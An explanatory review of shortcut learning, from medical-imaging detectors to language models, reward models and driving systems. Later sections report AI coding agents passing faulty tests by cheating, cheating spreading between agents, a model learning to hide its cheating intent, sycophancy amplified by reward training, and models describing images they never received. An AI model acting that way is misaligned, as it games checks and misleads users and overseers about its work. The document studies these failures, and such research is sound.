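Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt a well-known pneumonia detector and tested it on chest X-rays from a hospital system that had supplied none of its training data. Researchers call this external validation. The 158,323 X-rays came from three American hospital systems:

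| Hospital system | X-rays | With pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center | 112,120 | 1,353 (1.2%) |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 14,515 (34.2%) |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 39 (1.0%) |

When trained on NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays together, the detector had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two sites and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

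Pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai that the name of the hospital was a good predictor by itself. Suppose that a program ignores the picture and labels every Mount Sinai X-ray "pneumonia" and every NIH X-ray "no pneumonia". It catches 14,515 of the 15,868 pneumonia cases, or 91.5%. It also wrongly flags 27,881 of the 138,648 other X-rays, or 20.1%, and correctly passes the remaining 79.9%. For a program with only two possible answers, the AUC is the average of the share of cases it catches and the share of other X-rays it passes:

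(0.915 + 0.799) / 2 = 0.857.

Zech and colleagues did this with their test images and got 0.861.

A second network, trained only to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, was also right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but the token wasn't necessary. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Another network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images afterwards.

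This shows that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia detector used it. Its scores within each hospital are better evidence. When every test image comes from the same hospital, recognising the hospital is no help, and there the detector's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Now imagine a detector with exactly that skill that also scores every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. The hospitals' totals give the share of each kind of pair:

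| X-ray with pneumonia | X-ray without | Share of pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | 100% |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.4% | 80.5% |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | 73.3% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | 0% |

The overall AUC would be

0.731 + (0.184 × 0.805) + (0.068 × 0.733) ≈ 0.929,

almost exactly the 0.931 that the real detector got. Modest skill at reading X-rays, plus knowledge of the hospital, is enough to explain the whole score.

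The Indiana result therefore looks less like a collapse. The detector's AUC of 0.815 there is slightly higher than its AUC within either training hospital, and higher than the 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana for detectors trained on NIH or Mount Sinai alone. Training on both hospitals produced a very misleading test score, but it did not produce a worse detector than training on one. The Indiana figure is imprecise because it is based on only 39 pneumonia cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

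To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only each hospital's share of the cases.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
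| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the detector did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on. The detectors trained on unbalanced collections also did worse on the Indiana X-rays than the balanced one, which suggests that they had partly learned to identify the hospital instead of the disease. The evidence for this is weaker, because the confidence intervals for the Indiana results are wide and overlap.

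A smaller experiment isolated the effect of purple ink. Doctors often mark suspicious moles with it before surgery, so it may be common in training pictures of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe on photographs of the same 130 moles and melanomas with and without ink. Without ink, the network wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 harmless moles as melanoma. With ink it flagged 58, and when the researchers cropped the ink out it flagged only 3. Since the moles were the same each time, differences between patients cannot explain the result.

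### Why a network learns the easy cue

Geirhos and colleagues proposed a general account of such failures. A network can learn many different rules from the same pictures, and they sort these rules by the data each one works on. An overfitted rule works on the training pictures but fails on the held-out test set. A shortcut works on both but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule works on all three.

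"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the example of a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, moons were always in the other two corners, and the moons were smaller. A network could therefore get every training picture right by using shape, position or the number of white pixels. This network used position, and it did no better than guessing when the shapes were moved around. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was what mattered, and a million more pictures of the same kind would not have helped, which is why larger datasets rarely remove shortcuts.

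The rule a network learns depends on its design, data, loss and training method. Once a network has found one good cue, the usual loss does little to make it learn others. If a metal token lets a network give the correct answer a probability of 0.99, the loss is −log(0.99), or about 0.01. Learning what an infected lung looks like could reduce that loss only slightly, so the gradient barely pushes the weights in that direction.

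Geirhos and colleagues conclude that networks always learn the easiest solution. This claim is nearly circular unless one can predict which solution will be easiest, which they list as an unsolved problem. It is more useful as a warning about interpreting results. They compare shortcut learning to an experiment in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by telling apart subtle colours, until researchers discovered that the rats were smelling the paint. They advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score equally well. They also count reward hacking as shortcut learning, citing a program that learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose.

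### Outside data are needed

During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers trained many networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays almost perfectly. In many of these projects, the X-rays of Covid patients came from one source and those of everyone else from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way, using 408 Covid X-rays from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 others from the NIH. Any difference between the two sources, even one irrelevant to the disease, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

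The networks did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues found the same gap with simpler networks, so the size of the network did not explain it. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of Covid in the X-ray.

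They then tested cues by editing the pictures. They swapped the left-right markers between a Covid X-ray and a non-Covid X-ray, leaving the lungs unchanged. The network's estimated odds of Covid rose about a millionfold for the patient without it and fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient with it. They also swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the Covid images, also raised the odds. The marker figures come from one pair of X-rays, so they show that a marker can determine the network's answer, but not how often this happens.

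Taking both groups of X-rays from one region only partly helped. DeGrave and colleagues trained other networks entirely on X-rays from the Valencia region, and these did badly on the first collection. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained networks to tell Covid from other kinds of pneumonia. Networks trained on German Covid X-rays and American pneumonia X-rays had an AUC of 1.00 on new images from the same sources and 0.38 on images from elsewhere. A score below 0.5 means the cues the networks had learned tended to point to the wrong answer. Networks trained with both groups from Valencia scored 0.96 and 0.63.

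Ben Ahmed and colleagues also found a much cruder shortcut in earlier studies. Several had taken their comparison X-rays from children aged one to five, while the Covid patients were on average over 40. A network could have passed those tests by telling adults from children.

### Outside data are not enough

A shortcut can also work at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at hospitals they had not trained on. If more men than women tested positive at both the old and the new hospital, a network that recognised men would do better than chance at both. Some of the performance that networks kept at new hospitals may therefore also have come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of it came from signs of the disease, although they could not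 measure the share directly.

The clearest example of a wrong cue is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A drain is easier to see than the collapse, and hospitals everywhere use drains for this purpose. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network with an overall AUC of 0.87 for collapsed lungs. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had one. The network therefore did worse on untreated patients, whose lives might depend on the diagnosis.

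Testing at another hospital would not necessarily expose this, because most patients with collapsed lungs there might also have drains. Comparing treated and untreated patients is more useful, but someone has to think of doing it. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports a similar gap on a different collection, with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.77. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports a smaller gap for one medical vision-language model, 0.840 against 0.812.

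The same shortcut can look like sex bias. Earlier researchers had found that networks detected collapsed lungs better in one sex than in the other, but drains were also more common in one sex. When *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) made drains equally common in both sexes in the test set, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant.

More recently, researchers have looked for shortcuts without having to guess what they are. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise five heart and lung conditions in 93,203 chest X-rays from Spain, then blacked out parts of the test images. For all five conditions, the networks did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible.

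This comparison is weak because blacking out everything except the lungs removes more of the picture, and some signs, such as an enlarged heart, lie outside the lungs. Sourget and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty with a stricter test, which hid the whole rectangle around the lungs in both the training and the test images. The networks still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple statistical model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray got 0.60, so those facts alone don't explain the result. A radiology resident who looked at images with the relevant region hidden found only 2 of the 35 conditions present. The networks trained on complete images had AUCs from 0.56 to 0.72 when tested on American X-rays.

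### What the remedies achieved

If developers already know the shortcut, they can make the network pay more attention to the cases where it fails. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, sorted training examples into groups by their label and the misleading cue. They then looked for the weights that gave the lowest loss on the worst group:

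min_θ max_g E[ L(θ, x, y) for examples in group g ].

The symbols mean the same as in the formula for adversarial training, but the worst case is a group of examples instead of a change to a picture. In one test, most waterbirds in the training pictures appeared against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 pictures showed a waterbird on land.

At first the method often made no difference. A large network can fit every training picture, which brings the loss close to zero in every group, so there is no longer a worst group to improve. The method worked much better when the researchers stopped training early or strongly penalised large weights. With early stopping, the results were:

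| Task | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, new method | Average, ordinary training | Average, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 60.0% | 86.0% | 97.3% | 93.2% |
| Blond or dark hair | 41.1% | 88.3% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| How two sentences are related | 65.7% | 77.7% | 82.5% | 81.4% |

These are large gains for a small loss in average accuracy, but someone must know the misleading cue in advance and label it in every training example. This can be hard even for a familiar cue such as the chest drain. For *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), researchers had drain labels for only part of one collection. They trained another network to label the rest, then discarded the images for which its predictions were uncertain.

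Another approach, invariant risk minimisation, requires only the source of each example. It looks for features that predict the label in the same way in every training source, so that one simple classifier built on them is the best for all sources. This should exclude a token that appears with pneumonia at one hospital but not at another. It works only if the shortcut's link to the label differs between sources. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a related family of methods, which removes all trace of the source, cannot work when every Covid X-ray comes from one place, because removing the source would also remove the information that identifies Covid.

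For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine training methods on seven image collections, including the wildlife-camera pictures. They trained 45,900 networks, each time holding back one source, such as a camera site or a style of drawing, for the test. Ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods or better when they used a modern network, varied the training pictures and tuned every method with equal care. They also criticised earlier papers for not explaining how settings were chosen, because choosing them by looking at results from the held-back source lets the test data influence the model.

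Later results were similar. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022), ordinary training averaged 63.3% on five of these collections, compared with 61.6% for invariant risk minimisation and 60.9% for the worst-group method. This doesn't contradict Sagawa and colleagues, who built their groups around a cue they already knew was misleading. The groups in the later comparison were only different sources, and the methods had no information about which cue to ignore.

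Better data should help with any method. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) used images from 39 centres in seven countries to build free software that standardises X-rays and flags suspicious ones. The software completely removed text and markers from 88.5% of test images, and another 8.9% had none. But removing the markers doesn't remove every trace of the hospital, since Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital from most parts of an X-ray. Ben Ahmed and colleagues cropped their images to the area around the lungs before training, and their network still scored 0.38 on new sources.

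Ben Ahmed and colleagues also trained the network a little further on 80 Covid and 80 pneumonia X-rays from sources it had not seen. Its accuracy on those sources improved, but the researchers could not tell whether it had learned to recognise the disease or only the shortcuts in the new images.

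## Do language models learn shortcuts of the same kind?

If a network can still diagnose pneumonia when the lungs are hidden, it must be using something else. In 2018, two groups of researchers ran much the same test on text. They hid half of each question, and simple classifiers still answered many correctly.

### Half a question

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second must be true given the first, must be false, or could be either. To build SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 such pairs, researchers showed paid workers photo captions and asked them to write one sentence of each kind for each caption. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It classified 67.0% of the test sentences correctly, compared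 with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer.

The workers often made a sentence false by adding a word such as "no" or "nobody", and made one true by replacing "dog" with "animal". They tended to add a purpose when writing a sentence that might or might not be true. The instructions probably encouraged these habits, because their example included animals outdoors and puppies running "to catch a stick".

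Three leading systems, which read both sentences, did much worse on the questions that the classifier that saw only one sentence had got wrong. The best scored 86.5% overall but 72.7% on those questions. This is still far above guessing, so the systems had probably learned more than the workers' habits, although Gururangan and colleagues warn that the harder questions may contain clues of their own. Some of the clues also reflect legitimate knowledge, such as the fact that a dog is an animal.

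In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested classifiers that saw only one sentence of each pair. On six of ten datasets, these classifiers did better than always guessing the most common answer. On one dataset, their classifier scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published system. They recommended that researchers report this baseline for every new natural language inference dataset. The idea came partly from vision research, where earlier studies cited by Gururangan and colleagues had found that systems used similar clues to answer questions about photographs. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that such clues remain when language models write the sentences.

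### Grammar as a cue

The 2018 classifiers were small and learned a single task. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) looked for a shortcut based on grammar in modern language models, which are trained on trillions of tokens. For example, "Where is Paris located?" follows a particular sequence of adverbs, verbs and nouns, and a model might learn to answer questions with this sequence by naming a country.

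They trained three sizes of an open model, OLMo-2, on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own grammatical pattern. Shaib and colleagues then tested the models with the usual pattern for each fact and with a pattern borrowed from another subject. They also replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same grammatical type. These are the shares of correct answers:

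| Model size (weights) | Original words, usual pattern | Original words, borrowed pattern | Antonyms, usual pattern | Antonyms, borrowed pattern | Random words, usual pattern | Random words, borrowed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

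Substituting antonyms hardly lowered the score when the sentence kept its usual pattern, even though the meaning changed. The score fell a great deal with a borrowed pattern, even when the meaning stayed the same. If the models had only memorised that Paris goes with France, changing the pattern would not have affected the score. The largest model depended on the pattern at least as much as the smallest.

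In the paper's best-known example, a model still answered "France" to the question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" This example is unrepresentative of the results, because the models got at most 24% of such random-word questions right when the pattern was the usual one. The antonym questions, such as "Where is Paris undefined?", are much better evidence.

The experiment shows that a language model can learn this shortcut, but the training data made the shortcut unusually useful. All the training sentences were deliberately vague, saying, for example, that one thing "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" another. The grammatical pattern was therefore one of the few clues to which fact a sentence was about.

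Evidence from models already in use is weaker. When Shaib and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge the sentiment of short posts reworded with synonyms, it scored 0.69 with patterns they classed as familiar and 0.36 with the others. They call their GPT-4o and Llama 4 results "speculative" because they could not confirm that either model had trained on the relevant data. Some of the drop also comes from how they sorted the patterns. They classed a pattern as familiar if the model had answered the original wording correctly, and a model tends to do worse on questions like those it has already got wrong, whatever the reason. They did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

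### Passing an image test without the image

Researchers can repeat the half-a-question test on vision-language models by leaving out the picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini on six benchmarks of questions about images or videos. The models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy, and medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer without the images or videos.

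The models seldom pointed out that an image was missing. On a separate set of 200 questions about images that were not provided, the leading models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. GPT-5 wrote a standard radiology report, with normal findings, for a chest X-ray it had not received.

The 70–80% figure makes the benchmarks look somewhat worse than they are, because it includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with the pictures and 47.9% without them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Guessing alone would give 25%. If that is subtracted from both scores, the share it kept is

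(47.9 − 25) / (76.0 − 25) ≈ 45%.

This is still a lot for questions that are supposed to require a picture.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model with 3 billion weights on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading vision-language model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since it could not see the X-rays, it relied on regularities it had learned in how the benchmark's questions and answers were put together, which the held-out questions shared. The radiologists had presumably not studied the training questions beforehand.

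This result discredits the benchmark as a measure of reading X-rays, but it is much weaker evidence of how a vision-language model behaves when it does have the picture. A later step in the study is more useful for that. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions. With the pictures restored, the models answered 67–73% of these correctly, so the pictures must have helped them considerably.

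On a microscopy benchmark, the same three models answered only 15–23% of the remaining questions correctly, while guessing among five options would give 20%. But this cleaning method also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck, and keeps those whose wording points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues therefore treat the new scores as a way to compare the three models, not as measures of their ability.

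*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) tested more directly whether models use images. The researchers took 40 medical questions and replaced each picture with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. A model that ignored the pictures would mostly have kept its old answers and scored far lower, so GPT-5 was using them, though not reliably.

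Gu and colleagues also chose 175 questions that clinicians agreed no one could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% of them right with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images because it usually declined to answer, which was the most sensible response but was scored as wrong.

### What reward models prefer

A shortcut in a benchmark produces a misleading score. A shortcut in a reward model can do more damage, because training then shifts the language model toward outputs that the shortcut rewards.

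Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. They showed four reward models and three language models acting as judges pairs of answers with and without the exaggeration, and compared the models' choices with people's. The models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with the majority more than half the time.

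The training data contained only a weak version of some of these preferences. When only one of two answers used jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. A reward model can slightly lower its loss by learning to favor jargon, and then favor it where people would not. This resembles the X-ray studies, where models learned to treat a token beside the patient as a sign of disease.

Agreement with the user seems to have a different origin. The four reward models favoured it about as often as people did, so they had learned their raters' preferences fairly accurately. Unlike a preference for vague answers, which is an error in learning from the training data, a preference for flattery may reflect the data correctly, in which case better training on the same ratings would not fix it.

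Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training can turn such a preference into a habit. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning from human ratings, training changes the probability of each answer by the rule

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose that a user states something false and the model would agree in 30% of its answers. If agreeing earns one point more than correcting the user, and β is 1, the new share of agreeing answers is

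0.3e / (0.3e + 0.7) ≈ 54%.

If β is 2, it is 76%. Rewards usually vary between answers, so the result generally depends on whether agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(β × reward) than correcting ones.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which the user was wrong. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. On the questions where the reward favoured agreement, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often as the number of answers grew. On the other questions, the same procedure made the chosen answer more truthful.

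Developers have tried to remove these biases one at a time, with mixed success. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, compared five reward models on school mathematics problems. An older one favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to prevent this, favoured short answers instead and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues reduced the length bias by removing a single direction from the model's activations, but this did not work for the bias towards agreement, which was too difficult to separate from useful information.

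Some evidence also suggests that the biases are connected. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a language model to exploit either length or flattery increased both.

### Cheating the grader

Even in programming, where a computer can run the code and check the result, a model can earn rewards without solving the problem, because the tests can be wrong or incomplete. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how models from several developers got impossibly high scores on its tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code.

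The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code specially for the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost always cheated. Vaid recorded 20,111 agent sessions with six models across 17 experiments.

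Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. When the record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when it contained a cheat that the automatic checker had marked as accepted.

A record like this gives an agent both a working method and a reason to think that cheating is allowed. To separate the two, Vaid kept the code the same and changed the record's description of it. When the record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Permission also mattered when there was nothing to copy. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, and with an empty team record, agents cheated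 in 4 of 68.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Models differed widely. One accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

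Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The spread also depended on the problem. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. The results show how easily cheating can spread under these conditions, but not how often it spreads in ordinary use.

### Where the comparison with X-rays misleads

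Geirhos and colleagues counted reward hacking as a form of shortcut learning. But an X-ray network is trained only on pictures and labels. It has no information about the intended task beyond whatever predicts the label, not even that pneumonia is an infection of the lungs. Vaid's agents, by contrast, had the rule against cheating in their instructions. METR likewise reports that the models it tested showed awareness that users did not want such solutions, and disavowed cheating when asked.

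Ignorance of the task therefore does not explain the cheating well, nor the reward models' flattery. Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which a reward model ranked the right answer first when the user had suggested nothing. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five models still ranked a response that agreed with the user higher in 24–63% of cases.

METR concludes that the models seem misaligned with their users' goals. That would make the behaviour more like goal misgeneralisation, where a competent model pursues an aim its developers did not intend. Vaid's results allow a milder explanation. Some agents were told not to cheat, but also that any code passing the tests would be accepted, and they may have taken the second statement as permission. A model can also describe a task correctly without that description much affecting what it does.

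The difference affects how researchers find and fix the problem. They can't instruct an X-ray network to ignore a metal token, so they have to change its data or training. In one of Vaid's experiments, a warning from an honest teammate cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. But 82% still cheated when the warning came after the checker had already accepted a cheat.

Testing is harder for the same reason. An X-ray network that relies on a token in the image does so whenever the token is there, so researchers can cover it and see whether the output changes. Vaid's agents had the same weights throughout, and whether they cheated depended on a few lines in a shared file. A developer who tested each agent alone would have seen little cheating. The agents' written reasoning sometimes exposed the cheating, since they often cited the earlier acceptance as their reason for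 copying. But Vaid also cites an experiment in which developers penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, and the model learned to hide the intention and keep cheating.

### Does a shortcut show that a model understands nothing?

Shaib and colleagues ask whether language models use knowledge or are "only exploiting shallow syntactic patterns". Their results suggest that a model can do both. When they paraphrased the questions, which changed the grammatical pattern, the largest OLMo-2 model still answered 84% correctly within the usual subject, compared with 53% for the smallest. GPT-5 could answer some medical questions without the picture but did much better with it. Gu and colleagues found that newer models improved even on their stricter tests, though the gains were modest and the models were still brittle.

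The claim that language models only exploit shortcuts is no longer credible. The stronger evidence against it is that they have now proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and software has checked some of the proofs line by line. A model cannot find a proof that no one has written by relying on habits in how people write test questions.

If a model can reach a score through a shortcut, that score is poor evidence of the ability it was meant to measure. The model may or may not have that ability, and its success at a different task, such as writing mathematical proofs, does not settle the question. A hospital choosing a model to read scans would learn more by removing or swapping the scans and checking whether the model's answers change than by looking at its proofs.

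## What did driving systems teach about unfamiliar conditions?

Nobody can stage every situation that a self-driving car will meet on the road. Researchers had to deal with three problems that are often all called distribution shift. Familiar things look different at night or in snow, events occur that the developers didn't plan for, and a car's own small mistakes can put it in an unfamiliar position.

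### Fog, night, rain and snow

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, measured the effect of changed appearance. They drove around Switzerland with a camera and assembled 4,006 pictures, split almost equally between fog, night, rain and snow. A network had to label every pixel as one of 19 kinds of thing, such as road, person or traffic sign. Its score for each kind was

100 × (pixels where the network and the annotators both use the label) / (pixels where either does),

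and its overall score was the average of the 19.

HRNet, one of the leading networks of the time, trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in clear daylight, and scored 80.4 on test pictures from the same collection. On the new pictures it scored 35.3. RefineNet, an older network, did better there, with 43.7. When both networks trained on the new conditions, the order reversed, with 75.0 for HRNet and 65.3 for RefineNet. The better network had therefore lost more when the weather changed. The researchers also trained a third network, DeepLabv3+, on one condition at a time:

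| Training pictures | Score in fog | At night | In rain | In snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear days | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| Night only | 58.5 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| Same condition as the test | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 |

The clear-day pictures came from other cities and another camera, so the weather may not explain the whole gap.

Labelling one picture took 3.3 hours on average, which makes it attractive to adapt a network using unlabelled pictures of the new conditions. Sakaridis and colleagues tried eight methods of this kind on a network that scored 38.0 without adaptation and 55.3 after training on all 1,600 labelled pictures. Six of the eight lowered the score. The best raised it to 45.7, which recovers

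(45.7 − 38.0) / (55.3 − 38.0) ≈ 45%

of the gap. Training on just 100 labelled pictures did slightly better, at 47.1. These were the methods of 2021, but the result resembles what Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found for whole families of specialised training methods.

Labelled data worked much better and had no obvious downside. When HRNet trained on clear and bad weather together, it scored 81.2 on the clear-day test and 74.8 on the new pictures.

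### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

Collecting more pictures works well for fog, because developers can anticipate fog and photograph it, but it helps less with events that nobody thought to plan for. On the evening of 18 March 2018, on a route that Uber's test cars had driven about 50,000 times, one of the cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk.

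The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the software did next in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
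| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it also discarded its record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as a new, stationary object, even though she was walking steadily across the road.

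The car had time to stop. 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 20 metres per second. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, building up at 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop. By the time the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, about 23 metres remained.

Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber had programmed the software to hold off braking for one second, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, if full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would only slow the car gradually and sound an alert. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo, the car's maker, had built in.

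The operator was looking down towards where she had put her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and the state's weak oversight as contributing factors.

Better recognition might have saved the woman, since the software could sometimes predict that someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian would cross. But keeping a record of her earlier positions might have been enough, however the software classified her. After the crash, Uber made three changes that did not require a better image classifier. It made the software keep that record when an object's classification changed, allowed the strongest permitted braking when a collision was unavoidable, and made Volvo's system available again.

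### How small steering errors grow

Long before Uber's tests, researchers had noticed that a self-driving car's own steering errors could put it in unfamiliar conditions. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described a small neural network that took images from a camera and a laser range finder and produced a steering direction. The first version trained on simulated roads. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reported that the network could learn to steer a van in under five minutes by copying a human driver. But a competent driver stays near the middle of the road, so the network gets no examples of how to return there after drifting.

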